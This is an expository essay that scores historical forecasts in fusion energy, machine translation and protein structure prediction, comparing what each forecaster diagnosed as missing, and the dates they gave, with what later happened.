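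The forecasters of the 1950s were therefore wrong about both the obstacle and the date. Lawson's analysis stayed secret until 1957, but seeing it earlier would not have corrected them. It shows how long a plasma has to hold its heat, and they wrongly assumed that their containers would keep the heat in for that long.

### Five prices for a reactor

The tokamak changed attitudes toward fusion, and the 1973 oil embargo brought in money. In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the federal agency then in charge of fusion, published its plan for reaching a demonstration power station, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The planners explained that others would decide how badly the country needed fusion and what it would pay, so they worked out five funding paths, which they called Logics.

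| Path | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it runs (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I, level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | No total |
| Logic II, moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV, accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

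Up to a point, a faster programme would have cost less overall. Logic IV would have cost less than Logic II because the government would have paid to run the laboratories for twelve fewer years. Only the crash programme would have cost much more. ERDA warned that at Logic I's pace, a practical fusion power system "might never be built".

Under Logic III, the reference case, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981 and burn deuterium and tritium. A larger machine would follow in about 1985 to test ignition or serve as a prototype, and an experimental reactor would produce net electricity in the early 1990s. The demonstration reactor would open in 1998. Annual spending would rise from $410 million in 1978 to a peak of just over $1 billion in 1995.

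Nuclei in the tokamaks of 1976 had temperatures of 0.5 to 1.5 keV, while a reactor needed about 10 keV. Experimenters were heating plasmas with particle beams of about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need about 100 megawatts.

The planners identified 21 areas of necessary work, four of which were physics rather than engineering. One of the four was *scaling*, the question of how confinement changes as machines become larger and hotter. The planners noted that theory predicted a significant change in how plasma loses energy at temperatures above 1 to 2 keV.

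They also made the date of the demonstration reactor depend on tokamak results, which they would rate in 1979 as good, fair or poor. Good results would bring the date forward to 1995, and the pessimistic case put it back to 2005. If the results were poor, the plan gave no date and scheduled a reassessment for 1982.

ERDA judged that fusion power still needed to be scaled up, provided that confinement behaved as expected in larger machines. Its projected dates depended on both the funding and the physics.

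### The money that did not come

Congress wrote the plan into law in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. President Carter signed the act that October, but the government never carried out the plan. The energy crisis was ending, and the budgets of the 1980s and 1990s fell far short of what the plan required. The table compares the funding Logic III required with what the fusion programme received, using GAO's figure for 1979 and Dean's for the other years.

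| Fiscal year | Logic III (1978 dollars) | Actual magnetic fusion budget (dollars of that year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $430 million | $356 million |
| 1990 | $746 million | $318 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $365 million |
| 1997 | $703 million | $225 million |

The real gap is much wider than the table shows, because a dollar bought far less in 1997 than in 1978. The United States built no major new machine in the planned series after TFTR. In 1990 another panel set 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant and asked for a budget of $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year and told the Department of Energy, which had taken over from ERDA, to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The department then adopted a programme with no target date.

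That is close to ERDA's description of Logic I, research at an arbitrary level to develop basic understanding. The warning attached to Logic I is therefore the only one of the plan's five forecasts whose condition was met. It is hard to judge whether the warning was right, because "might never" is compatible with almost any outcome.

Dean thinks that physicists would probably have achieved ignition in a magnetic machine by 2004 if the government had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak, as the 1990 panel had assumed it would. This is plausible, but nobody can check it, and Dean chaired the committee that drew up the 1976 plan, so it is a planner's view of what the plan could have done. Lack of money was not the only reason the plan stalled. Dean also reports that many scientists criticised the tokamak for its complexity and likely cost, and that a revolt in the early 1990s slowed the American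 tokamak effort further.

The 1998 date can't be scored because its funding condition was not met. The diagnosis as a whole can't be scored either, unlike those behind the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, whose projects were funded.

### The parts that somebody did pay for

Some of the programme's forecasts can be checked for accuracy because the programme received the money for them. Federal spending on fusion rose from about $75 million in 1973 to an estimated $500 million in 1979. Spending over the six years to 1979 was nearly one and a half times the total for the previous 23 years.

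Officials repeatedly predicted when magnetic fusion would reach breakeven. In 1970 they told Congress that by 1980 they would prove scientific feasibility, which means getting out more energy than goes in. In 1973 they said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and breakeven would come in the late 1970s, and they gave the same date in 1975. By 1979 they expected breakeven in the mid-1980s, from TFTR.

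The government paid for TFTR, and Princeton built it. Dean counts it, together with the Joint European Torus (JET) in England and JT-60 in Japan, as having reached conditions approximating breakeven, but none of them reached breakeven in actual energy released. In 1996 TFTR set the record triple product for a tokamak, but at more than 40 keV, above the range in which a higher triple product reliably means a higher gain. JET achieved the highest gain of any tokamak in 1997, which was still below 1. No magnetic machine had passed 1 as of August 2026. The forecasts of the 1970s missed by more than forty years. Lack of money explains only part of that, since TFTR, which was supposed to reach breakeven, ran until Congress had it shut down in 1997.

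GAO had doubted the forecasts in 1979. Its auditors pointed out that parts of the fusion program were still basic research, so it was "premature to assume" that researchers had identified all the problems. They recommended that the Department of Energy describe fusion as a long-term option with unknown commercial potential. The department agreed that fusion was a long-term option, but wanted any such description to mention the high potential payoff too.

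The distinction between two ways of running a tokamak plasma, L-mode and H-mode, has since become central to tokamak design, but neither ERDA nor GAO listed it. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), describes L-mode as the ordinary state, in which the plasma is relatively relaxed. In H-mode, the edge stays hotter and the plasma reaches a higher pressure. ERDA described five problem areas for tokamaks (heating, scaling, plasma shape, impurities and refuelling) but did not mention the two states in any of them.

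This supports GAO's doubt, although the omitted discovery, H-mode, makes fusion easier. A costed plan can leave out helpful discoveries as well as obstacles, so its total may be too high or too low.

### A laser that was paid for

*Inertial confinement* is an alternative to holding a plasma with magnetic fields. Lasers or particle beams vaporise the surface of a tiny fuel pellet. As the surface blows outwards, the recoil drives the rest of the fuel inwards until it is dense and hot enough to fuse. The fuel can burn only in the instant before it flies apart.

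American laser fusion had better funding than magnetic fusion after 1980 because it belonged to the defence programme, which could use the results in weapons research. Its forecast dates were also too early. In 1975 officials told Congress that laser fusion would reach breakeven in fiscal year 1978. In May 1978 the 20-beam Shiva laser at Livermore produced 27 billion fusion neutrons. GAO reported that breakeven needed more than 100,000 times as many. Officials then moved the date to between 1984 and 1988 and planned a larger laser, Nova.

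The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser costing several billion dollars, followed at the same laboratory. In 2004, while it was under construction, Dean described its aim as igniting a pellet in a single shot around 2010. In August 2021 a shot started a burn that spread through the fuel, and on 5 December 2022 another shot released 1.5 times as much energy as the laser delivered, making it the first controlled fusion experiment of any kind to pass breakeven. In April 2025 that ratio reached 4.13.

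NIF's planners were right that a laser of that size could ignite a pellet, but the date they predicted was about twelve years too early. Predictions from the 1970s were off by decades. The gain at NIF also nearly tripled between December 2022 and April 2025, so the facility alone did not determine the result. A swap test would require firing 2010 pellets with today's laser and comparing the results, and Wurzel and Hsu's data do not include one.

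Even here, the marks apply to ignition, not power stations. NIF's gain compares fusion energy with the energy in the laser light, not with the much larger amount of electricity needed to produce it. In 1979 researchers thought a commercial plant would need a gain above 20. Wurzel and Hsu put the figure for inertial fusion at about 100. GAO also reported that a glass laser, the type then in use at Livermore, could fire about once an hour, whereas a power station would need about ten shots a second. Most researchers expected to need a different kind of laser or beam.

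The triple product also stops being useful once a pellet ignites. The burning fuel then blows itself apart sooner, so the best shots have lower triple products than some weaker ones. A forecaster can use a threshold measure up to the threshold, but has to measure NIF's progress since then directly as gain.

### Stronger magnets from outside

The strength of the magnets largely determines how big a tokamak has to be. A magnetic field's pressure grows with the square of its strength, and in a given design the plasma's pressure can reach a roughly fixed fraction of the magnetic pressure. Doubling the field therefore allows four times the density at the same temperature. Fusion power grows with the square of the density, so each cubic metre gives sixteen times as much, and a much smaller machine can produce the same power.

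High-temperature superconductors make such fields practical. They carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than older superconductors, and they keep working in stronger magnetic fields. ERDA's planners already counted superconducting magnets among the things a reactor would need, but in 1976 they could not have bought one of this kind at any price. The materials are an outside ingredient because they came from physicists working outside fusion. Fusion engineers still had to develop the magnets, and CFS proved its first large prototype only in 2021.

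CFS, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is using these magnets in SPARC, a tokamak in Devens, Massachusetts. According to Shankland, outside experts who reviewed the early design agreed that it would pass breakeven if the company could build the magnets. This is the company's own account, but it clearly identifies the magnets as the missing piece, and the company has since tested 13 of the main ones. SPARC will be about the size of existing mid-sized machines, with a field of up to 12.2 tesla. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) predicts an output of 50 to 100 megawatts and a gain of more than 10.

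In August 2026 the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company expected to start operating it in the coming months and to raise its power gradually towards breakeven.

ITER, an international tokamak in southern France, relies on size instead. Its plasma chamber holds 1,400 cubic metres, and it is designed to reach a gain of 10. Design work began in late 1985, after a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. The United States withdrew in 1998 but is now a partner again, alongside the European Union, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that workers installed the seventh of the nine segments of the machine's core on 25 and 26 November 2026. The last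 two are due by the second quarter of 2027. Full research operation should begin in the mid-2030s, according to *ITER 국제기구 부사무총장 "中, '인공태양' 프로젝트에 중요한 기여"* (2026), a Korean-language report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. ITER roughly corresponds to the ignition machine that ERDA's reference path scheduled to be running in 1985, so that step is about fifty years late.

The two machines come close to a swap test of the tokamak. ITER makes the known design larger, while SPARC adds magnet technology from outside the field. If ITER reaches its goal, the planners of 1976 will have been right that a larger tokamak could do it. If only SPARC does, the missing ingredient will have been better magnets. The test will be imperfect, because both teams can draw on decades of experience, including H-mode, that ERDA's planners did not have.

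### Which forecasts can be marked

| Forecast | Diagnosis | Mark | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American researchers, 1951–58 | The known containers will do | Wrong | Reactor within ten years | Wrong |
| US officials on tokamaks, 1970–75 | Larger tokamaks will reach breakeven | Not yet known | By about 1980 | Wrong |
| ERDA, Logic III, 1976 | Money and larger tokamaks will give a power station | Blank | 1998 | Blank |
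| GAO, 1979 | Some problems may still be unknown | Mostly right | None before 2025 | Right |
| NIF's planners, 2004 | A laser of this size will ignite a pellet | Right | Around 2010 | Wrong |
| CFS, 2026 | A tokamak with stronger magnets will pass breakeven | Not yet known | Soon after SPARC starts | Not yet known |

GAO gets credit for its date because it warned Congress that fusion would not become a significant source of energy before the second quarter of this century, even if every milestone was met. It had the easier task, though, because an auditor can predict a delay without identifying its cause.

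Despite its blank marks, ERDA's plan still had some use as a forecast, because a reader in 1976 could have treated its first step, TFTR, as a test of the rest. TFTR was supposed to reach breakeven by the mid-1980s. Its failure to do so was evidence against the planners' dates, whatever Congress did about the later machines, but much weaker evidence against their diagnosis, because a machine that falls short may only be too small.

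CFS's forecasts will be easier to judge than ERDA's because the company has already raised $4 billion. If SPARC runs and does not pass breakeven, CFS will not be able to blame a lack of funding. The company also promises that ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia, will supply the grid in the early 2030s.

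## Public demonstrations and an expert review: machine translation

Fusion researchers could plot their machines against a known threshold, but researchers in machine translation, or translation by computer, had no such number. Sponsors and the public judged the field mostly from a demonstration in New York in 1954 and a report by a committee of experts in 1966. The demonstration suggested that a few years of ordinary work would solve the problem. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later argued that computers would never translate as well as people. The committee then concluded that nobody could predict when useful machine translation would arrive.

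### Weaver's four suggestions

In July 1949 Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity that funded research, sent about two hundred acquaintances a memorandum called *Translation*. Weaver admitted he was no expert on languages and suggested four ways a computer might translate.

The first dealt with words that have several meanings. A reader who sees a page through a slit one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. The meaning becomes clear if the slit widens to show enough words, *N*, on each side. Weaver wanted researchers to measure how large *N* had to be for different kinds of writing. A dictionary of every possible phrase was infeasible, because even with a vocabulary of only 2,000 words and five words on each side, it would need about 2 × 10³⁶ entries.

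The second was an argument from logic. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that a suitably built machine can draw any valid conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver inferred that translation was solvable in principle, to the extent that language is logical.

Weaver's third idea came from wartime codebreaking. A mathematician had deciphered a coded message of about 100 words without knowing that it was in Turkish, a language he could not read. Weaver guessed that the method relied on how often letters and groups of letters occur. He suggested that a Chinese book might be an English book in "the Chinese code". On this view, translation with a known error rate was almost surely possible, though perfect translation almost surely was not. Weaver urged researchers to begin with statistical studies of meaning.

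The fourth suggestion was to find what all languages have in common. Weaver compared speakers of different languages to people shouting from separate towers that share a basement. He suggested translating by going down from one language to this common base and coming up in another.

The third suggestion is the closest to the methods that later succeeded, but Weaver thought the fourth "the most promising approach of all". He expected it to need a great deal of work on the logical structure of languages before anyone could mechanise it, so he thought that knowledge of language was missing and that computers were nearly ready. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out to him that Basic English, a simplified form of the language, gives words such as "get" a great many uses. Weaver replied that a vocabulary of 2,000 words and all their two-word combinations came to four million entries,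 which was not a formidable number for a modern computer.

### Sixty sentences in New York

Léon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University in Washington, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came away wanting to try a practical experiment. He persuaded IBM to lend a computer and a programmer, and on 7 January 1954 they showed the result to the press. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and the machine printed English translations, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

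IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the experiment an unqualified success and quoted Dostert's forecast that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important fields and several languages. Dostert also estimated that scientific writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules, while the demonstration had used six. He expected the same method to work with more rules and a bigger dictionary, so he was diagnosing a missing scale-up.

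The historian John Hutchins has reconstructed how the program worked. According to Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, the dictionary held 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each item had at most two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The program handled an ambiguous word in this way:

1. It looked up the stem *ugl-*, which can begin the Russian word for "coal" or the one for "angle". The dictionary listed both.
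2. A code on the stem directed the program to check the code on the next item, which was the ending.
3. The ending *-a* carried the code for the second meaning, so the program printed "angle". The ending *-ya* led to "coal".

Other rules reversed two neighbouring words, or left one out. All the rules looked only at adjacent items.

Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who wrote the rules, chose sentences they could handle. He used no negatives, no questions and no sentences with more than one clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no word for "the" or "a", so a translator has to decide where English needs one, and Garvin's sentences needed very few. The dictionary stored some verbs whole, with an English form such as "is determined", so the program never had to work out their grammar.

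In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins later assembled 65 sentences from Garvin's records, the newspapers and other reports. Of these, 51 use one of five verbs: prepare, obtain, produce, determine and construct. "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal" count as separate sentences. The newspapers preferred the more varied sentences about law, politics and military affairs. Garvin had written dictionary entries and codes specially for those sentences, so they were the weakest evidence of what the program could do with new text.

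The audience saw good English and inferred that the method worked. But when the same person chooses the sentences and writes the rules, good output shows only that the rules fit those sentences. It gives no estimate of the error rate on text the rule-writer has not seen, or of how fast the number of rules will grow. Reporters did mention the 250 words and six rules, and Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wrights' first flights. But the Wrights' machine had flown in real wind. The demonstration was closer to Langley's models, though even those had flown outdoors.

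A proper test soon followed, with much less publicity. In June 1956 Georgetown received a large government grant and recruited more than twenty researchers. They examined the coding of the 1954 program for a few months and decided not to continue with it. Dostert's diagnosis had failed within about three years of the demonstration. Other research groups had distrusted the demonstration from the start, but newspaper readers and sponsors could not easily have known that.

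*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a later Georgetown demonstration with the same weakness. The team mostly translated text that it had already prepared for the machine. When it put in a text that was only partly prepared, the output was sometimes not even grammatical. Bar-Hillel named two fair ways to check such claims, neither of which the team had tried. An outside body could choose varied texts and compare the machine's output with a qualified translator's, or the team could publish the whole program.

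### The box in the pen

In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made Bar-Hillel the first person appointed to work on machine translation. By 1960 he thought many research groups were still pursuing an impossible goal, which he called fully automatic high quality translation: output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human editing. His argument, in the appendix *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), rests on a short passage in which a child, Little John, looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

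The argument runs as follows:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator must choose.
2. Every competent reader chooses the enclosure at once.
3. The surrounding words do not settle the matter. Readers choose correctly because they know how big pens, toy boxes and playpens are.
4. A computer has no such knowledge, and no dictionary or program supplies it.
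5. Therefore no "existing or imaginable program" will let a computer choose correctly, except through a special fix that would fail on the next example.

Step 3 was a reply to Weaver. Bar-Hillel agreed that a reader can work out a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding text, but only if the reader is intelligent. Weaver had extended the claim from human readers to computers without noticing the difference.

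Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually attacked step 5 by suggesting giving the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia", and called the idea "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine and so on, without having memorised any of this. A machine would have to make such inferences when it needed them, and nobody had a serious proposal for how it could.

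Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked better than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence whose words have two possible translations each on average may have tens of thousands of possible versions. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four cuts this to about eighty. The remaining four words are the hardest, so settling them would take many times the effort already spent, even though the program seems to have done most of the work.

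Bar-Hillel was right that a program needs knowledge from outside the passage to translate "pen", and the systems of the 1950s had no such knowledge. His mistake was to assume that people would have to write it down, fact by fact, along with rules for using it. Today's language models learn by predicting words in enormous amounts of text. They translate the toy-box passage correctly using whatever they picked up from that text, without anyone having entered the size of a playpen.

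That result also shows that Weaver was partly right. Other words do carry enough information to determine a word's meaning, but the useful ones are spread over millions of other documents rather than the *N* words on each side.

The passage itself is now a weak test because it is famous, and a model's training data may include discussions of it. Bar-Hillel's paper contains a better kind of test, a pair of sentences with the same words in swapped positions: "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." A program that uses only which words occur together will treat both alike. A tester could write any number of new pairs like this, which would also expose the special fixes that Bar-Hillel expected.

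Bar-Hillel came close to naming the method that worked. In his survey of the field, he wrote that he did not believe machines would ever translate well consistently unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". But he treated this as one more reason why MIT's ambitious programme faced a very hard task, and recommended that practical projects pair a machine with a human editor instead. He thought such partnerships had a serious chance of becoming commercial within a few years.

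### What the committee found

By 1964 the US government had been funding machine translation for about a decade. The three agencies involved, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned.

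ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) begins with the demand for translation. English was already the main language of science, and the committee found more translators than work. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee saw no reason for the government to spend heavily to mechanise a small, badly paid trade that was already meeting the need.

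It then looked at quality. An outside study had timed and tested people reading Russian scientific papers in three English versions: a human translation, raw output from the US Air Force's system, and that output corrected by a human editor. The table shows how much worse readers did with the two machine versions than with the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension level |
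|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Bar-Hillel's hope of a commercial partnership between machine and editor had not come true either, at least in Washington. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for outside translators. The federal translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and its translations were better. Documents took an average of 109 days to pass through the Air Force system.

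The committee printed samples from four recent systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and noted that the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this was unfair, since the four systems were translating ordinary text and the 1954 program had been built for its sentences. The objection is sound if the aim was to measure ten years of progress. But the comparison shows how misleading the 1954 sentences had been, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

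ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and attributed the problem to missing insight. Yngve was sure that fully automatic translation would come one day, but he said it needed basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and how soon anyone would get it was "anybody's guess".

The committee recommended spending on practical help for human translators, such as faster production and computer-made glossaries, and on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. In a German experiment, translators without a glossary for their text had needed 66% more time on average than those who had one. The committee said the government should support computational linguistics as a science and not judge it by its use for translation. In a separate statement, Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million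 a year for four or five centres. He wrote that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive" and that researchers could meet the real problems only with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

The sponsors took up the criticism of machine translation more readily than this advice. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and left the public believing that machine translation was hopeless. This effect is easy to exaggerate, because the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and Texas continued until 1975. Hutchins also corrects the committee's best-known figure, the $20 million it said the government had spent on machine translation. Much of that money went to computer equipment and other research, and the true sum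 was probably nearer $12 or $13 million.

Hutchins's main criticism is that ALPAC considered only American officials' and scientists' need for translations from Russian, and overlooked the needs of international business. If he is right, part of ALPAC's verdict was about demand for machine translation rather than what was holding the technology back.

### Learning from translated text

Work on rule-based translation resumed in the 1980s, and Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation* that operational systems first appeared in any number in that decade. Translation was much easier within a narrow subject, as Weaver had expected. From 1977, the Canadian system METEO translated about 80,000 words of weather forecasts a day from English to French.

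Between 1988 and 1993 a group at IBM took up Weaver's codebreaking idea in earnest. To translate a French sentence *F*, the computer imagines that somebody wrote an English sentence *E* and that it came out in French. It looks for the most probable *E*:

1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(*E* given *F*) = P(*E*) × P(*F* given *E*) ÷ P(*F*).
2. P(*F*) is the same whatever the English sentence was, so the computer needs only the *E* with the largest P(*E*) × P(*F* given *E*).
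3. It estimates P(*E*), the chance that somebody would write that English sentence, from a large collection of English text.
4. It estimates P(*F* given *E*) from sentences paired with their translations.

The fourth step depends on which French word goes with which English word, and the computer has to work this out from the paired sentences. It starts by treating all pairings within a pair of sentences as equally likely, then counts how often each pairing occurs. Suppose the text contains "la maison" with "the house" and "la porte" with "the door". "La" occurs with "the" twice, but only once with "house" and once with "door". The next round of counting therefore gives more weight to pairing "la" with "the", which makes "maison" more likely to go with "house". After many rounds over a large text, the computer has a table of probabilities for word pairings, without anyone writing them by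 hand.

Many researchers were hostile to this work, because the models contained almost no grammar and the field had long ago turned against statistics. In 1960 Bar-Hillel had dismissed enthusiasm for statistics as a leftover from the early 1950s, and advised builders to "never let the machine make decisions by itself on purely frequential reasons". The IBM models made their decisions in just that way. Bar-Hillel's reason was that a machine that always picks the most likely version will produce smooth sentences whose errors the reader cannot see, which is still a fair description of how modern systems go wrong.

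The translated text needed to build such a system in the 1950s existed on paper. ALPAC reports that the federal translation service published 273,449 pages in fiscal year 1964, or about 80 million words if a page held 300. Typing text onto punched cards cost about half a cent a word by Bar-Hillel's figures. At that rate, typing ten million words of Russian and as many of English would have cost about $100,000, less than 1% of even Hutchins's lower estimate of what the government spent.

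Computer memory was a much bigger obstacle. A table that pairs 2,000 Russian words with 2,000 English ones has four million entries, the same number that Weaver had thought manageable. The magnetic drums of the IBM 701 used in 1954 held 8,192 numbers, and all its storage held about a million. A programmer could have left out pairs that never occur together, but real text needs a far larger vocabulary. In the late 1950s, one American group was compiling a dictionary of about 200,000 entries. ALPAC noted that work on language had played "a distinctly minor role" in improving computer hardware. Memory was therefore an outside ingredient that the computer industry would supply whatever translation researchers did.

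IBM's successors translated short phrases instead of single words, and by the 2000s phrase-based systems were standard. From 2014, researchers replaced the tables of phrases with neural networks, programs whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples. These networks take in the whole sentence and produce the translation word by word. Google switched its translation service to a neural system in 2016, and translation research produced the Transformer in 2017.

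In the same year, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles published something close to a swap test. They trained a phrase-based and a neural system on the same text, starting with a small sample and adding more. With little text, the phrase-based system was far ahead and the neural one was almost useless. As the text grew, the neural system improved faster and eventually overtook the phrase-based one.

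| | Little text | A great deal of text |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based (old method) | Poor | Good |
| Neural (new method) | Almost useless | Better |

The answer depends on what counts as a working system. If a rough but understandable translation is enough, the old method works with the new resources, so the missing piece was scale. If the system has to beat the best phrase-based result, neither the old method with the new resources nor the new method with the old resources is good enough, so both the idea and the text were missing. A researcher who compared the two methods on a small sample would have dropped the one that later did better. But the test varied only the amount of text. Both systems ran on 2017 computers, and neural networks need much more computing power than phrase tables.

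The 1954 rules fare worse. Georgetown's team gave them up as soon as it had the money to extend them, and ten more years of writing rules produced the output that ALPAC printed. More careful rules eventually gave usable results, especially in narrow fields like weather forecasts, but the method Dostert wanted to enlarge would not have worked at any size.

### Diagnoses and dates

| Forecaster | Diagnosis | Mark | Date | Mark |
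|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver, 1949 | Statistics and the common structure of languages are missing; computers are nearly ready | Partly right | None | Blank |
| Dostert and IBM, 1954 | More rules and a larger dictionary will do | Wrong | Three to five years | Wrong |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Knowledge of the world is missing, and no program can have it | Mostly right | Never | Wrong |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Basic knowledge of language is missing | Partly right | Not soon, and not predictable | Right |

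Weaver loses marks for preferring the universal language and for his claim about computers. Hutchins (1995) points out in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* that researchers in the early 1950s were short of computer memory and could get no help from linguists, so Weaver was at least right that the study of language had been neglected.

Bar-Hillel's diagnosis was the most specific of the four. He named an ingredient, explained why existing methods could not supply it, and gave an example that anyone could use to check his claim. His only mistake was to conclude that the problem was impossible because nobody knew how to solve it, an error that Clarke called a failure of imagination. For languages with plenty of text, machines now produce the kind of translation that Bar-Hillel had ruled out "altogether".

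ALPAC was right that something basic was missing, but it expected linguists' theories of grammar and meaning to supply it. The systems that succeeded used hardly any of those theories. Pierce's remark that researchers needed to work with large collections of text was closer to what worked, though he wanted the text to test theories rather than to replace them.

ALPAC's date also deserves less credit than the table suggests, because the report discouraged the work whose success it was forecasting. But more money would probably not have brought that success much sooner, since the computers of the 1960s were not powerful enough for the method that later worked.

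## A blind test every two years: protein structure prediction

The Georgetown translation demonstration misled people because the same team chose the sentences and wrote the rules. Biologists who predict protein shapes have avoided that problem since 1994 by holding a contest in which none of the entrants knows the answers. The results cover three decades of work on a problem whose difficulty people blamed on slow computers, too few known structures or the lack of a good method.

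### One chain, one shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. Genes determine their order. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can find the shape by experiment, for example by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays through them, but this can take months or years. Reading the amino acid sequence from a gene is far cheaper, so biologists wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence.

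Experiments by the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen around 1960 suggested that this was possible. Anfinsen unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, with chemicals that also broke the four bonds linking parts of its chain. The eight ends of those bonds can pair in 105 ways, but when Anfinsen removed the chemicals, the chain refolded with the correct pairs and the enzyme worked again. Nothing else from the cell was in the test tube, so the sequence alone must have determined the shape.

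In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying all the possibilities. A common version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take only three positions. The chain then has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.
2. Suppose the chain tries ten trillion shapes a second. Trying them all takes about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, or more than 10²⁷ years.
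3. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, and many proteins fold in less than a second.

A computer cannot search blindly either. It has to simulate the forces that guide the real chain or take a shortcut that nature does not use.

### A contest with hidden answers

The contest, called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), takes place every two years. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence but withhold the shape. Research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result.

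The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessor lays the predicted chain over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. A prediction with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its amino acids within those distances scores 60.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who entered his own program in the 2018 contest, gives a rough guide to the scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, those with a roughly correct overall shape about 50, and those with an accurate one about 70. Scores rise above 90 when the small details are right too. The organisers also used 90 as a threshold in their 2020 press release, quoted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*. CASP therefore had a threshold, as fusion did, though its scores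 also depend on how hard each year's proteins are.

### Three explanations for slow progress

Some researchers thought that the main thing missing was computing power. The forces between atoms are well understood, so a fast enough computer could simulate the chain as it folds. A rough calculation shows how fast it would have to be:

1. Atoms jiggle so quickly that the simulation has to advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A protein that folds in a ten-thousandth of a second needs 10¹¹ steps.
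2. A small protein and the water around it contain about 30,000 atoms, which make roughly 10⁹ pairs. At 1,000 operations a pair, each step takes 10¹² operations.
3. The whole simulation takes 10²³ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ a second would need about three years.

In December 1999 IBM announced a five-year, $100 million project to build a computer of that speed, Blue Gene, and chose protein folding as its first major task. The first Blue Gene machine became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2004. Stanford researchers took a cheaper route with Folding@home, which split the work among many thousands of volunteers' computers. According to *Introduction to Bioinformatics* (2009), this allowed simulations thousands to millions of times longer than before at that level of detail, although the program treated the surrounding water as a smooth background. In 2008 the private laboratory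 D. E. Shaw Research completed Anton, a computer with chips designed only for simulating molecules. By 2011 simulations on Anton had folded twelve small proteins, of 10 to 80 amino acids, into shapes close to the real ones.

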